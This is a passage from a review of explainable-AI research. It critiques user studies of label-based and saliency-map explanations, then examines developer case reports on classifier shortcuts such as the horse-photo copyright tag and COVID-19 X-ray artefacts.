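This matters for the case for joint models because, as Roy and colleagues acknowledge, GoogLeNet alone could produce segments if one grouped frames with similar labels. They expect the joint model's segments to be much better because its labels are more accurate. On the cooking videos, however, the full system was only slightly more accurate than the network alone, so many of the segments would be similar. The dynamic layer might still make a noticeable difference by linking neighbouring frames. If the network missed the carrot for two frames,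 it would split one segment into two, and the layer could close the gap.

An experiment with four groups could separate the contribution of the segments from that of the label combinations and scores. All four groups would see the system's answers. One would also see the segments, another the label combinations and scores, a third both, and the fourth only the answers. If the segments alone produced most of the gain, the probabilities would need another justification, such as their usefulness to developers. Adding a fifth group that sees segments from GoogLeNet would show how much the joint model contributes to the segments.

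Neither cooking experiment included saliency maps, so neither can support the claimed advantage over them. A fair comparison should give both groups the same marked segments and vary only what accompanies them. A group that saw only heat maps would be at a disadvantage, because users usually have to find a moment in a two-minute video, which a marked segment helps them do, and a heat map on a single frame shows only a place in the image. A pixel method could also supply its own segments by covering each stretch of video in turn, recording how far the score for "carrot" falls, and marking the stretches with the largest drops.

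### Scores as a guide to what needs checking

Users could decide which answers to check from confidence scores, but not from segments. If the system's wrong answers tend to have low scores, a user with little time can accept the high-scoring answers and watch the video only for the rest. The cooking experiments did not test this, because no group saw the scores without the other parts of the explanation.

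Users may also have been unsure what the scores meant. Nourani and colleagues describe them both as probabilities and as each label's "contribution" to the most likely explanation, which are different quantities. A score of 0.9 for "cutting board" could mean that a board is almost certainly in the segment, or that the board was important for the system's conclusion. A user deciding whether to check for a carrot needs to know which meaning applies.

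Research on other systems is mixed on how much detail explanations should give. Nourani and colleagues summarise a 2015 study by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan of a decision-support system for clinicians. More detailed explanations increased trust but could lead to over-reliance, while less detailed ones led people to rely too much on their own judgement. Nourani and colleagues also cite Lim and Dey, who found that more detailed explanations could make users disagree with a system more. These studies compare amounts of detail, so they do not isolate the effect of showing only a confidence score, and they give no reason to assume that showing probabilities will lead people to trust a system to the right degree.

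The way the researchers selected questions would have distorted a test of the scores in any case. Suppose that in normal use the system answers 92 per cent of questions correctly, and that 90 per cent of the answers with a score of 0.9 are right. An experiment in which 20 per cent of the answers are wrong has 2.9 times as many wrong answers per right answer as normal use. If the researchers pick at random among the right answers and among the wrong ones, then for every 90 right answers with a score of 0.9 there will be about 29 wrong ones instead of 10. Only 76 per cent of the answers with that score will then be right, so users who trust a score that is perfectly calibrated for normal use will accept too many wrong answers.

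A fair experiment on confidence scores would keep the system's errors at their natural rate and include enough people or questions to observe those errors. It would also need to check the scores' calibration first.

### When the system is less accurate

Roy and colleagues (2021) conclude from their experiments that explanations bring users' estimates of a system's accuracy closer to the truth when the system is highly accurate and the task is easy. When the system is inaccurate, they write, explanations make users overestimate it and so increase over-reliance.

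The researchers' reported experiments do not directly support either half of this lesson, because none of them compared an accurate system with an inaccurate one. In the first experiment, the system was right on 80 per cent of the questions for everyone who saw its answers. The researchers measured perceived accuracy in two ways and found no significant difference between users with and without explanations. In the kitchen study, the students estimated how accurately the system recognised individual labels, including several that it recognised badly. This was the closest the group came to testing explanations of an inaccurate system, and the explanations had no significant effect on these estimates either.

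An earlier experiment by members of the group did vary accuracy, using a simulated image classifier. According to Nourani and colleagues' summary, people who saw meaningless explanations underestimated the system's accuracy compared with people who saw meaningful ones or none. The lesson, however, concerns explanations that make people overestimate accuracy.

Two results do give the warning some support. In the first experiment, users with explanations accepted slightly more of the system's wrong answers. In the second, students with explanations were more confident but did not predict better. The first experiment also allows a rough estimate of when explanations would do harm overall. Explanations reduced errors by 5 percentage points when the system was right and increased them by 3 points when it was wrong. If these effects were the same at every level of accuracy, explanations would increase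 total errors only for a system that was right less than 37 per cent of the time. If the true increase were 13 points, the upper end of the confidence interval, the threshold would rise to 72 per cent.

The effects would probably change, since people who often see a system fail may start to check its answers more carefully. They may also depend on the user. Nourani and colleagues cite work by Schaffer and colleagues in which explanations helped people who were less familiar with a task, but led more familiar users to over-rely on the system. Almost everyone is familiar with kitchens, so the balance between help and over-reliance could be different for laboratory technicians checking an unfamiliar procedure. To test the lesson properly, researchers would have to run the same task with systems that are, say, 60 and 95 per cent accurate, each with and without explanations, and count how often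 users accept wrong answers.

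## Experiments with users of saliency maps

Other researchers have tested heat maps of single photographs, instead of videos, on users. Their participants predicted a network's answers, rated maps, said which object a map referred to, or matched a highlighted region to a concept. Success at one of these tasks does not imply success at another.

### Predicting the network's answer

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) asked 631 people to predict how ResNet-50 had classified photographs from ImageNet. Each photograph came with two labels, the true one and an alternative, and participants chose the one they thought the network had given. For example, the network classified one photograph of a barn as a flagpole. Each person judged about 150 photographs and never learned whether their predictions were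 right.

Participants also saw a heat map, example images of the two categories, both or neither, depending on their group. In the barn photograph, the map marks the weathervane as more important than the building, so a viewer might suspect that the network had not labelled the photograph "barn". Some groups saw the map as a colour overlay and others as a version of the photograph with the unimportant parts blurred, but the format made no significant difference.

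The researchers chose the photographs so that the network was wrong on two thirds of them. The table compares people who saw no explanation with people who saw both a map and examples chosen to be helpful.

| Correct predictions | No explanation (76 people) | Map and examples (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Network right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Network wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

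Someone who always recognised the true label and assumed that the network did too would predict the network's answers with 100 per cent accuracy when it was right and 0 per cent when it was wrong. Participants who saw no explanations came closer to this pattern than to random guessing. Yang and colleagues call this tendency belief projection, meaning that people who know little about a system assume it sees as they do. They had seven raters judge how easily they could tell each pair of categories apart. The easier a pair was to tell apart, the better participants predicted the network's correct answers and the worse they predicted its mistakes, as belief projection implies.

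Comparing all the groups separates the effect of the maps from that of the examples, which the table cannot do. Maps multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about 1.5 when the network was wrong and by about 0.6 when it was right. Examples did not make a significant difference on average. Those chosen to be helpful led to more correct predictions than random ones when the network was right, but not significantly more when it was wrong.

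### Insight or suspicion

Yang and colleagues conclude that maps help people detect errors. But a map could produce the same result merely by making people more suspicious of the network. In an experiment where two thirds of the network's answers are wrong, anything that makes people expect more mistakes will raise their scores.

If maps helped people distinguish the network's mistakes from its correct answers, the odds of choosing the true label should fall more when the network was wrong. The reported effects imply that the odds fell by about 35 per cent when it was wrong and about 43 per cent when it was right, so by this measure maps made people doubt correct answers at least as much as mistakes. In the table, the share choosing the true label does fall more on mistakes (from 67 to 56 per cent) than on correct answers (from 85 to 79 per cent). But comparing odds is fairer, because the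 same change in odds moves a percentage further near 60 than near 85.

A group that saw maps taken from other photographs would have been a useful control, like the swapped explanations in the first cooking experiment. If those maps had raised scores by the same amount, the gain could not have come from what the maps showed about the network. It would also be useful to compare the maps with a simple warning that the network was usually wrong.

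The high error rate also affects how the result applies in practice. Explanations raised the accuracy of people's predictions by 11.4 percentage points when the network was wrong and lowered it by 6.4 points when the network was right. If these effects were the same at every level of network accuracy, explanations would improve predictions overall only for a network that was right less than about 64 per cent of the time. Hooker and colleagues measured ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet at about 77 per cent. At that accuracy, people would correctly predict 73 per cent of the network's answers without explanations and 71 per cent with them.

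In this task, Yang and colleagues showed participants the map for the answer they had to predict, which gave them a clue that the prediction task in the first cooking experiment did not. Someone can use such a clue without learning anything that would help with the next photograph. The task measures how well a map conveys the network's answer, and showing participants the answer as a word, such as "flagpole", would convey it completely.

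### How people read a map

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) tried to predict what people would conclude from a particular map. Their preregistered experiment used the same kind of task with 89 photographs, 59 of which ResNet-50 had misclassified. One group of 41 people saw only the photographs and labels, while another group of 46 also saw heat maps. Neither group saw example images, so this experiment better isolates the effect of the maps.

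In 73 per cent of trials, people without maps expected the network to give the true label. Maps raised the accuracy of people's predictions by 14 percentage points when the network was wrong and lowered it by about 3 when the network was right. The average gain was 8 points, but maps made predictions worse on 33 of the 89 photographs.

Given these effects, maps would help on balance for any network less than about 82 per cent accurate. The results of the two experiments therefore conflict on whether explanations would help people predict ResNet-50 at its usual accuracy. Both suggest that explanations would make people's predictions slightly worse for a network that is right 95 per cent of the time.

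Yang and colleagues propose that people compare the map with the one they would have drawn themselves. They asked other participants to outline the important parts of each photograph. Of these, 65 outlined the true object and 72 outlined what the network might have used if it had given the alternative label. The researchers used the average outlines to represent the maps that people expect for each label.

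The theory then applies Bayes' rule. Let *x* be the photograph, *e* the map and *c* a label. A person's belief that the network answered *c* is

P(*c* | *e*, *x*) = P(*c* | *x*) × *p*(*e* | *c*, *x*) / (the sum of the same product over both labels).

P(*c* | *x*) is the belief without a map, which the researchers took from the group that saw none. The other factor depends on the similarity *s* between the map and the average outline for *c*:

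*p*(*e* | *c*, *x*) = λ exp(−λ(1 − *s*)).

The similarity is 1 if the map and the outline have the same pattern and 0 if they do not overlap. The constant λ determines how much a mismatch counts, and the researchers fitted it to the data.

Suppose a photograph shows a carrot on a cutting board and the two labels are "carrot" and "cutting board". Before seeing the map, a viewer gives "carrot" a probability of 0.8. The map is brightest on the board, so it is more similar to the outline for "cutting board" (0.8) than to the one for "carrot" (0.3). If λ is 5, seeing the map multiplies the odds on "cutting board" by exp(5 × 0.5), or about 12. The odds rise from 1:4 to about 3:1, and the probability rises from 0.2 to about 0.75.

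The viewer is right if the network answered "cutting board". But a network that recognises carrots by the boards beneath them would produce much the same map for the answer "carrot", and the viewer would be wrong. That map would be faithful and would show what a developer needs to know, yet the experiment would count it as a failure. An unfaithful map that traced the carrot would have led to a correct prediction. A map's score in this task therefore depends partly on how well it matches people's expectations, regardless of what the network did.

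The theory predicted people's answers well, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual accuracy across the photographs. Much of this correlation may come from the beliefs people held before seeing a map, since the researchers measured those beliefs on the same photographs. Leaving out the comparison with the outlines increased the mean squared error by 0.014 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.004 to 0.024). The content of the maps thus seems to have influenced people, which is evidence against suspicion being the whole explanation. However, the researchers did not test a model in which every map lowers confidence in the network by the same amount, and such a model might also have done better than one that ignores maps.

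If people read maps this way, a viewer needs a good idea of where the evidence should be. The 2021 experiment fits this, since maps were most useful for exposing the network's mistakes on familiar categories. Someone who cannot tell a silky terrier from a Yorkshire terrier has no clear expectation to compare with the map.

Expertise could therefore make maps more useful, but it does not protect people from being misled. Yang and colleagues cite Kaur and colleagues (2020), who found that practitioners can over-interpret explanations in ways that support false beliefs, and Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), who found that some explanations can lead experts to make mistakes and misplace their trust. Even if maps helped experts predict a network's output, the experts' own decisions might not improve. A radiologist normally sees the network's answer and must decide whether to accept it, whereas the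 participants in these experiments had no decision of their own to make.

### Rating the maps

Asking people for their opinion of a map is much easier than testing what they have learned from it. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) recruited 65 graduate students with at least a year of computer vision experience. The students rated input-gradient maps for 20 small images, ten of clothing from the FMNIST dataset and ten photographs from CIFAR-10. For each image, they saw maps from three networks in random order, without knowing which network had produced each map.

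The networks differed only in how the researchers built and trained them. One had ordinary training. Another had adversarial training, in which a program makes the small changes to each training image that most increase the network's error, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly. The last combined adversarial training with a filter that blurs the network's internal feature maps.

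On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), students rated whether the explanation gave enough information to understand the model's decision and whether it made them trust the classification. They later compared maps side by side and chose the one that was easiest to understand. The table also gives each network's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and its maps' scores on ROAD, the erasure test that fills in removed pixels from their surroundings. Higher ROAD scores are better.

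| Training | Sufficiency | Trust | Chosen as clearest | Accuracy | ROAD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% | 90.9% | 0.20 |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% | 80.5% | 0.23 |
| Adversarial with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% | 80.8% | 0.24 |

The students trusted the classifications of the ordinary network least, although it was the most accurate of the three. On the clothing pictures, its accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher than that of the two adversarially trained networks. Those networks did better on deliberately altered CIFAR-10 images, classifying about 54 per cent correctly, compared with 5 per cent for the ordinary network. But the images in the study were unaltered, and the statement about trust concerned the classification of the image shown to the student.

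The maps differed much more in their ratings than in their fidelity. On the clothing pictures, the ROAD scores were almost equal, at 0.22, 0.21 and 0.23. The small rise on CIFAR-10 may partly reflect ROAD's bias towards blurry maps. The three maps of an image also describe three different networks, so each could be equally faithful to its own. If the ordinary network responds to scattered pixels, a noisy map of it is correct.

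The students' comments suggest that they judged the maps by how plausible they looked rather than by their fidelity. They described the ordinary network's maps as too noisy and praised the blurred network's maps for matching the object better.

Bhusal and colleagues describe the higher-rated maps as more sufficient and trustworthy in people's perception, which is accurate as a claim about perception. No question in the study had a right or wrong answer, so a student who misunderstood every network could still have given the top rating to every question. Even the best maps scored only a third of a point above the middle of the scale for sufficiency. The kitchen study suggested that people can feel they understand a system better without predicting it any better.

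Preferences can be informative. In a separate study by Yang and colleagues, people slightly preferred sets of example images that the researchers' method had selected as helpful to random sets, and strongly preferred them to misleading ones. The helpful examples also improved predictions when the network was right. Preference and usefulness agreed in this study, but the researchers could know this only because they also measured prediction.

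### Saying which object a map refers to

Vision-language models such as CLIP compare a photograph with any text, so a user can request a saliency map for "dog" or for "sheep". If the photograph shows a horse and a dog, the map for "sheep" should be blank. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) shows that common methods often highlight the animals that are present instead.

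Their explanation starts from how these models represent words. Each text becomes a long list of numbers, or vector, and texts with related meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. Any vector for "sheep" can be split into a multiple of the vector for "dog" and a remainder at right angles to it. If the saliency method is linear in the text vector, the map splits in the same way:

map for "sheep" = cos θ × map for "dog" + map for the remainder,

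where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Among the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, cos θ averages 0.59 and never falls below about 0.10. With a value of 0.6, the map for "sheep" contains 60 per cent of the map for "dog", although the remainder may cancel some of it. Bilgiç and colleagues correct the map by removing the parts of the text vector that it shares with a list of other words. The linear relationship is only approximate for some methods.

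They tested the correction with 200 people and 50 photographs, each containing at least two kinds of object. Five saliency methods produced maps for three words per photograph, with and without the correction, for a total of 1,500 maps. Each participant saw 30 of these, plus one more map as an attention check. For each map, they said which of two named objects the model was focusing on, or that it was focusing on neither, and rated their confidence. After seeing the correct answer, they rated how well the map helped them understand it.

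The correction improved all three measures. It accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in accuracy that remained after allowing for the choice of saliency method, as calculated from the reported test statistics. The corresponding figure for the saliency method is about 15 per cent. The correction had a smaller effect on confidence, at about 2 per cent. The correction is therefore worth considering when making a map, but the choice of method matters more.

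The list of words to remove consisted of just two objects in the photograph and one that was absent, so it contained the alternatives that participants were choosing between. This favoured the correction, because in ordinary use nobody knows in advance which objects a viewer might confuse. The correction also usually improved results in computational tests with longer lists, which were generated by language models or taken from existing vocabularies, but people did not judge those maps.

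It is also unclear what the corrected map is faithful to. If the model gives "sheep" a fairly high score because of the dog, a map that highlights the dog correctly explains that score. The corrected map explains the score for a different text vector, which the model did not use. Bilgiç and colleagues partly answer this concern with insertion and deletion tests that score with the original vector. The combined result improved for three of four saliency methods and was virtually unchanged for the other, so the corrected maps are no worse at locating the pixels that affect the original score. Still, the uncorrected map would be more useful to a developer who wants to know why a model found a sheep where there is none.

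An explanation in labels avoids the problem these participants had, because a user who reads the word "dog" doesn't have to guess which object it refers to, although they may still have to guess where the dog is.

### Maps with a name for each region

An explanation can both locate a feature in the image and name it. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) divides a heat map into parts with names such as "yellow beak". A language model first lists visual features for each class. A segmentation model then searches photographs for those features, and the method discards any that it rarely finds or that cover too little of the object.

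For each remaining name, the researchers average the network's internal signals over image segments that contain the feature and, separately, over segments that contain other features. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the network's internal space. The method uses this direction to detect the feature in a new photograph and combines the result with a relevance map from LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation).

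To estimate how much a feature matters, the method blanks out its region and measures the relative drop in the network's probability for the class:

*w* = (*p* − *p* without the region) / *p*.

If the probability of "hornbill" falls from 0.90 to 0.60 when the beak disappears, *w* is about 0.33. The final heat map is the sum of the maps for the individual features, each weighted by its *w*.

In one test, 58 people saw a photograph with one highlighted concept and chose the best match from five candidates, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. All the candidates belonged to the same object class, and ten typical image samples represented each one. The competing methods were ACE, which finds concepts by clustering pieces of images, and MCD (Multi-Concept Decompositions).

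| Method | Correct matches | Recognisable concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% |
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% |

ConEx was clearly the best of the three at matching, though the test covered only five classes and each person made only five choices per method. MCD's concepts seemed recognisable more often than ACE's, but people matched far fewer of them correctly, which again shows why opinions and performance need to be measured separately.

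Elisha and colleagues conclude that their explanations are more intuitive than those of earlier methods. The test supports this for the two other concept methods, but it had no group with plain heat maps, so it can't show that adding names improves on a heat map. The names may have played no part, because people chose between sets of pictures. People can also recognise a beak without understanding how much the network depends on it or being able to predict what it would do with a bird whose beak is hidden.

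The names also create a fidelity problem, because they come from a language model and a segmentation model rather than from the network being explained. Blanking out the beak can show that something in that region matters, but not that the beak's yellow colour does. The network might respond to the beak's shape or to the unnatural hole left by its removal. Recolouring only the beak would test whether its colour matters.

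Choosing names by how well they cover the object could also hide an important kind of fault. If a network recognises carrots by the cutting boards beneath them, the explanation should include the name "cutting board", but a filter that favours parts of the carrot may remove it. The researchers suggest that human-friendly concepts may reduce the influence of accidental correlations on explanations. But when the network itself relies on such a correlation, a faithful explanation has to include it.

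### What a comparison with labels would need

None of these experiments compared heat maps with label-based explanations or used probabilities from a joint model, so they do not test the advantage that Roy and colleagues claim for probabilistic queries. The nearest evidence comes from the 2021 experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which some participants chose between real category names and others between "Category A" and "Category B" with example images. Real names multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about 1.3 when the network was right and 1.07 when it was wrong. The names did not explain the network's reasons, so this small benefit came from understanding the question better.

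Repeating the same prediction task with label explanations would not be a fair test. An explanation such as "flagpole, 0.72" contains the answer, so people would score almost perfectly without understanding anything about the network. People shown heat maps would score lower only because the maps convey the answer less clearly.

Participants would instead have to study explanations of one set of images and then predict the system's answers on new images shown without explanations. The new images should include cases where a person's own judgement is a poor guide, such as a carrot in a bowl for a network that relies on boards. They should also include enough ordinary cases, such as a carrot on a board, to show whether people have understood the network or merely become suspicious of it. People who understand the network will predict failure for the bowl and success for the board, while people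 who are only suspicious will expect more failures on both.

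## Case reports of developers looking for a model's faults

Participants in the user experiments predicted, checked or rated a system's answers. A developer usually has the right answers already and wants to know why the system gets some of them wrong, and whether it gets others right for a reason that won't hold in other settings. Often nobody has identified the fault yet, so the developer has to notice something odd, guess the cause, test the guess by changing the input or the model, and find out how often the fault recurs. An explanation helps mainly with noticing the problem and guessing its cause.

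### A debugging tool for the cooking and laboratory models

*DETOXER* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes a debugging tool for the system that recognises activities in videos. Below the video player, the tool draws a horizontal strip for each label, coloured at each second by the label's marginal probability. These heat maps run over time and contain no information about pixels. Next to each video, the tool lists five prominent labels, the false-positive rate (for labels the system reports although they are absent) and the false-negative rate (for labels it misses). Another panel gives both rates for each object across all the videos.

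A developer could calculate the error rates for any classifier by comparing its output with human annotations. The strips need only a probability for each label at each moment, and Nourani and colleagues say the tool works with any activity recognition model that can supply one. Much of the tool's value therefore doesn't depend on a joint model.

In the case studies, one experienced machine-learning designer from the research team used the tool on the cooking model and on six Wetlab videos. In the cooking videos, false positives for "pineapple" led him to scenes where the person was handling a cucumber. The system often missed bowls because it gave them probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.6.

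The laboratory model missed the salt bottle about 70 per cent of the time, although its overall accuracy was about 84 per cent. The strips showed that "salt bottle" was nearly always missing when "get" and "pipette" were present. A query then returned a probability of 0.98 that the system reports only "get" and "pipette" when all three labels apply. The 2021 article by Roy and colleagues describes a similar but imagined case, involving an orange and a cutting board.

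It is unclear how the explanation layer could have answered this query. The layer gives the probability of the true labels given the network's outputs, but the rule gives the probability of the system's labels given the true ones. Counting annotated frames would give the same kind of probability without a joint model. As in the orange example, the fault may be in the recognition network or in the layer, and comparing the network's raw outputs with the final labels would show which.

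The designer also found that the cooking model's strips for "cut" and "peel" broke into fragments one or two seconds long. The dynamic layer links neighbouring frames partly to prevent such flicker, but it evidently left many gaps. The laboratory model instead tended to keep labels on for longer.

Nourani and colleagues suggest repairs, such as better training data for bowls and a training penalty for flicker, but they don't report retraining the model, so a developer can't tell whether the diagnosis was good enough to act on. The laboratory faults may also not be typical. If the designer examined the model from the accuracy tests, he was mostly looking at errors on its training data, because it had trained on five of the six videos.

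### The plate and the frying pan

Roy and colleagues illustrate the tool with a different fault. A developer sees a video with many false positives, finds a false-positive rate of 20 per cent for "plate", and notices that the probability of "plate" rises whenever a frying pan is in the frame. The example is probably hypothetical, since the 2021 article says that a developer "might notice" this and the pan is not among the faults that *DETOXER* describes. However, the article's next sentence refers to "these findings".

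Although invented, the example shows how a developer can find a source of error that the system's fixed vocabulary doesn't name. If the system has no label for frying pans, the strips show only that "plate" rises at certain moments, and the developer finds the pan by watching the video at those moments. This works when the unnamed thing is visible and causes errors that show the developer where to look.

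### Fifteen students with the debugging tool

In a separate usability study, 15 computing students spent up to 30 minutes looking for errors in the cooking model while thinking aloud. They then rated how much they had used each part of the tool and how helpful it was, and reported using the strips significantly more than the overall error rates and the bar charts for objects. Ten students worked through individual videos, two started from the charts, and three changed their approach.

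The preference for single videos matters because the charts are meant to expose faults that recur across videos. Nourani and colleagues conclude that the study demonstrates the tool's effectiveness. The ratings show that students could use the tool and mostly liked it, but the article doesn't report how many errors they found or how many of those were real, and no group searched without the tool.

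### The tag in the horse photographs

In the best-known case involving pixel saliency maps, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Their average precision on horses was almost equal, at 81.6 and 80.5 per cent.

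The team computed heat maps for both classifiers with LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation). The network's map was brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's was brightest on a small copyright tag in the lower left corner. The team then searched the dataset and found similar tags in about a fifth of the horse pictures.

To confirm the fault, they edited the tag out of a horse picture. The Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. They also pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, and the classifier reported a horse. These edits show that the classifier used the tag, whether or not LRP is faithful in general. Researchers call this kind of fault "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand language but was reading its questioners' faces (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations,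 and Confounders*, 2024).

In this case, a saliency map led experts to a cue that, by their account, had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. The conditions were favourable because the tag was visible, confined to one part of the picture and common. If a fifth of horse pictures have the tag, a random sample of ten has an 89 per cent chance of including at least one that does. If only one picture in a hundred had it, the chance would be about 10 per cent. The team also had a second classifier whose maps looked different.

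The deep network had a fault of its own, which Lapuschkin and colleagues missed when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye. The network accepts only square images, so the software pads the borders of other images. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence for an aeroplane. The team discovered this with SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which computes heat maps for a set of images and groups similar maps for a person to interpret. They then changed the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

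SpRAy also helps show whether a classifier relies on the same evidence across many pictures. For the Fisher-vector classifier, it divided the horse pictures into four groups. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other show-jumping equipment in another, and on the tag in the remaining two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures. A single map could not have shown that relying on the tag was one of several regular strategies.

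### COVID-19 classifiers for chest X-rays

In the second case, the researchers had reason to expect a fault before they drew any maps. Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that these teams had taken their positive and negative images from different sources. They built a similar dataset that combined 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital system. In this dataset, any consistent difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly.

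They trained networks on this dataset and tested them on X-rays from a region of Spain, where the networks lost half their predictive performance. Simpler models did no better. The loss remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so infections that leave no trace on an X-ray do not fully explain the loss.

Saliency maps suggested what the networks were using. Some maps highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. Many also highlighted the image edges, arrows added to a published figure, or the letters that identify the left or right side of the body (laterality markers).

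To check these suspicions, DeGrave and colleagues trained generative networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and the reverse. The networks changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders. Such networks learn whatever separates the two sources, so their changes show which cues were available. The classifiers' answers changed reliably with the transformed images.

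The researchers also edited X-rays directly. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image moved the predictions in the expected direction. Swapping random patches of the same size, an important control for the disturbance that any edit may cause, moved them significantly less. Moving the collarbones up to the top border raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, which suggests that the networks used the patient's position.

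DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanations should be required before such systems are used in clinics. They already knew from the origin of the data and the test in Spain that something was wrong, and the maps narrowed down what it was. But they also give a good reason not to rely on outside tests alone. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, so a classifier could use either as a shortcut and still do well at a new hospital.

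### Planted signals that nobody mentions

To find out how well explanations work when the developer suspects nothing, researchers need models whose faults they already know. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues made such models by adding a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays or identified dog breeds.

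They confirmed each fault by adding the signal to images that the model had placed in other classes. If the model then placed more than 85 per cent of these images in the signal's class, they classed it as dependent on the signal. They classed a model as normal if every signal moved fewer than 10 per cent of the images to its class.

For the tag, the table gives the similarity between each method's maps and an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match. All the images contain the tag.

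| Method | Bone age, dependent model | Bone age, normal model | Dogs, dependent model | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps mark the tag when the model depends on it, but almost as strongly when it does not. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matches the tag better for the normal model than for the dependent one. A developer who saw a bright tag could therefore hardly tell whether the model used it, which is why the edits in the horse and COVID-19 cases were necessary. The measure is the structural similarity index, whose weaknesses may explain some of the resemblance. For the blurred background, no method scored above 0.35 on any task, even for models that depend on it.

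The researchers also compared maps of dependent and normal models on images without the signal, to imitate a developer who doesn't know what to look for. They took high similarity as a sign that the developer wouldn't notice a fault from the maps. On bone age with the tag, Guided Backprop had a similarity of 0.75, but the other methods had only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' own scale. These numbers only partly support their pessimism. Gradient maps might differ as much between any two normal networks, and comparing two such networks would show whether they do. A developer with one faulty model also has no clean copy to compare it with.

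Even a perfectly faithful map will reveal that a model relies on a tag only if the developer looks at an image with the tag, and at the map for the class that the tag predicts. When an image contains no tag, the model must use something else, and the map will show that instead.

### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

The same paper tested whether people could use explanations to reject a faulty dog-breed classifier. About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One of the two groups received a warning about possible spurious signals.

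Besides SmoothGrad, the study included two other explanation methods, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept, such as "hospital tag", that the user defines with example images. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on an answer. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | No warning, normal model | No warning, dependent model | Warning, normal model | Warning, dependent model |
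|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led unwarned participants to reject the faulty models, and that only TCAV led warned participants to do so. The medians are slightly more favourable to the explanations, since unwarned users of SmoothGrad and TCAV rated the dependent model one point below the normal one, while unwarned participants without explanations rated the two equally. But the lower rating was still 3, the middle of the scale, which would hardly stop a deployment, and it doesn't show that participants had found the signal.

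The comparison of SmoothGrad with TCAV is relevant to the wider dispute over whether to explain decisions with pixels or labels. Both methods are post hoc, so the comparison does not test models that explain their own decisions. Among people who had been warned, TCAV users rated the dependent model 2, compared with 3 among SmoothGrad users. They also rated the normal model lower, at 3 compared with 4, so both groups rated the dependent model one point below the normal one. The named concepts may have made people more cautious without making them better at telling the models apart.

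*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes a more positive position, arguing in its full title that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious correlations. It too compares explanations from models with and without a spurious signal. A measurable difference would show that the explanations contain a trace of the fault, but a person with only one model might still overlook it.

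### Faults that labels or maps would miss

The developers of the horse classifier would probably have missed the tag if they had used the debugging tool for videos instead of saliency maps, because the benchmark had no label for it. The tool also directs attention to errors, whereas the tag helped the classifier label the test pictures correctly, since many of them had the same tags. Such a tool reveals a shortcut only once the annotated data include cases where the shortcut fails.

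Saliency maps would be just as awkward for finding the salt bottle fault, which was a relation between three labels over many frames, because each map covers only one output in one frame. A developer could draw a map for every frame with a missed bottle and might eventually notice the pipettes, but the strips showed the pattern at once. The flickering labels would be even harder to find with maps, since that fault lies in how the output changes over time.

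Some cues have no name in the vocabulary and no specific location in the image. The blurred background was nearly such a cue, since it covered a large area with no distinct object in it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images of COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays. If a network detects sharpness from the fine texture of the lungs, its saliency map will highlight the lungs, and a radiologist may take this as a sign that the network has found the disease.

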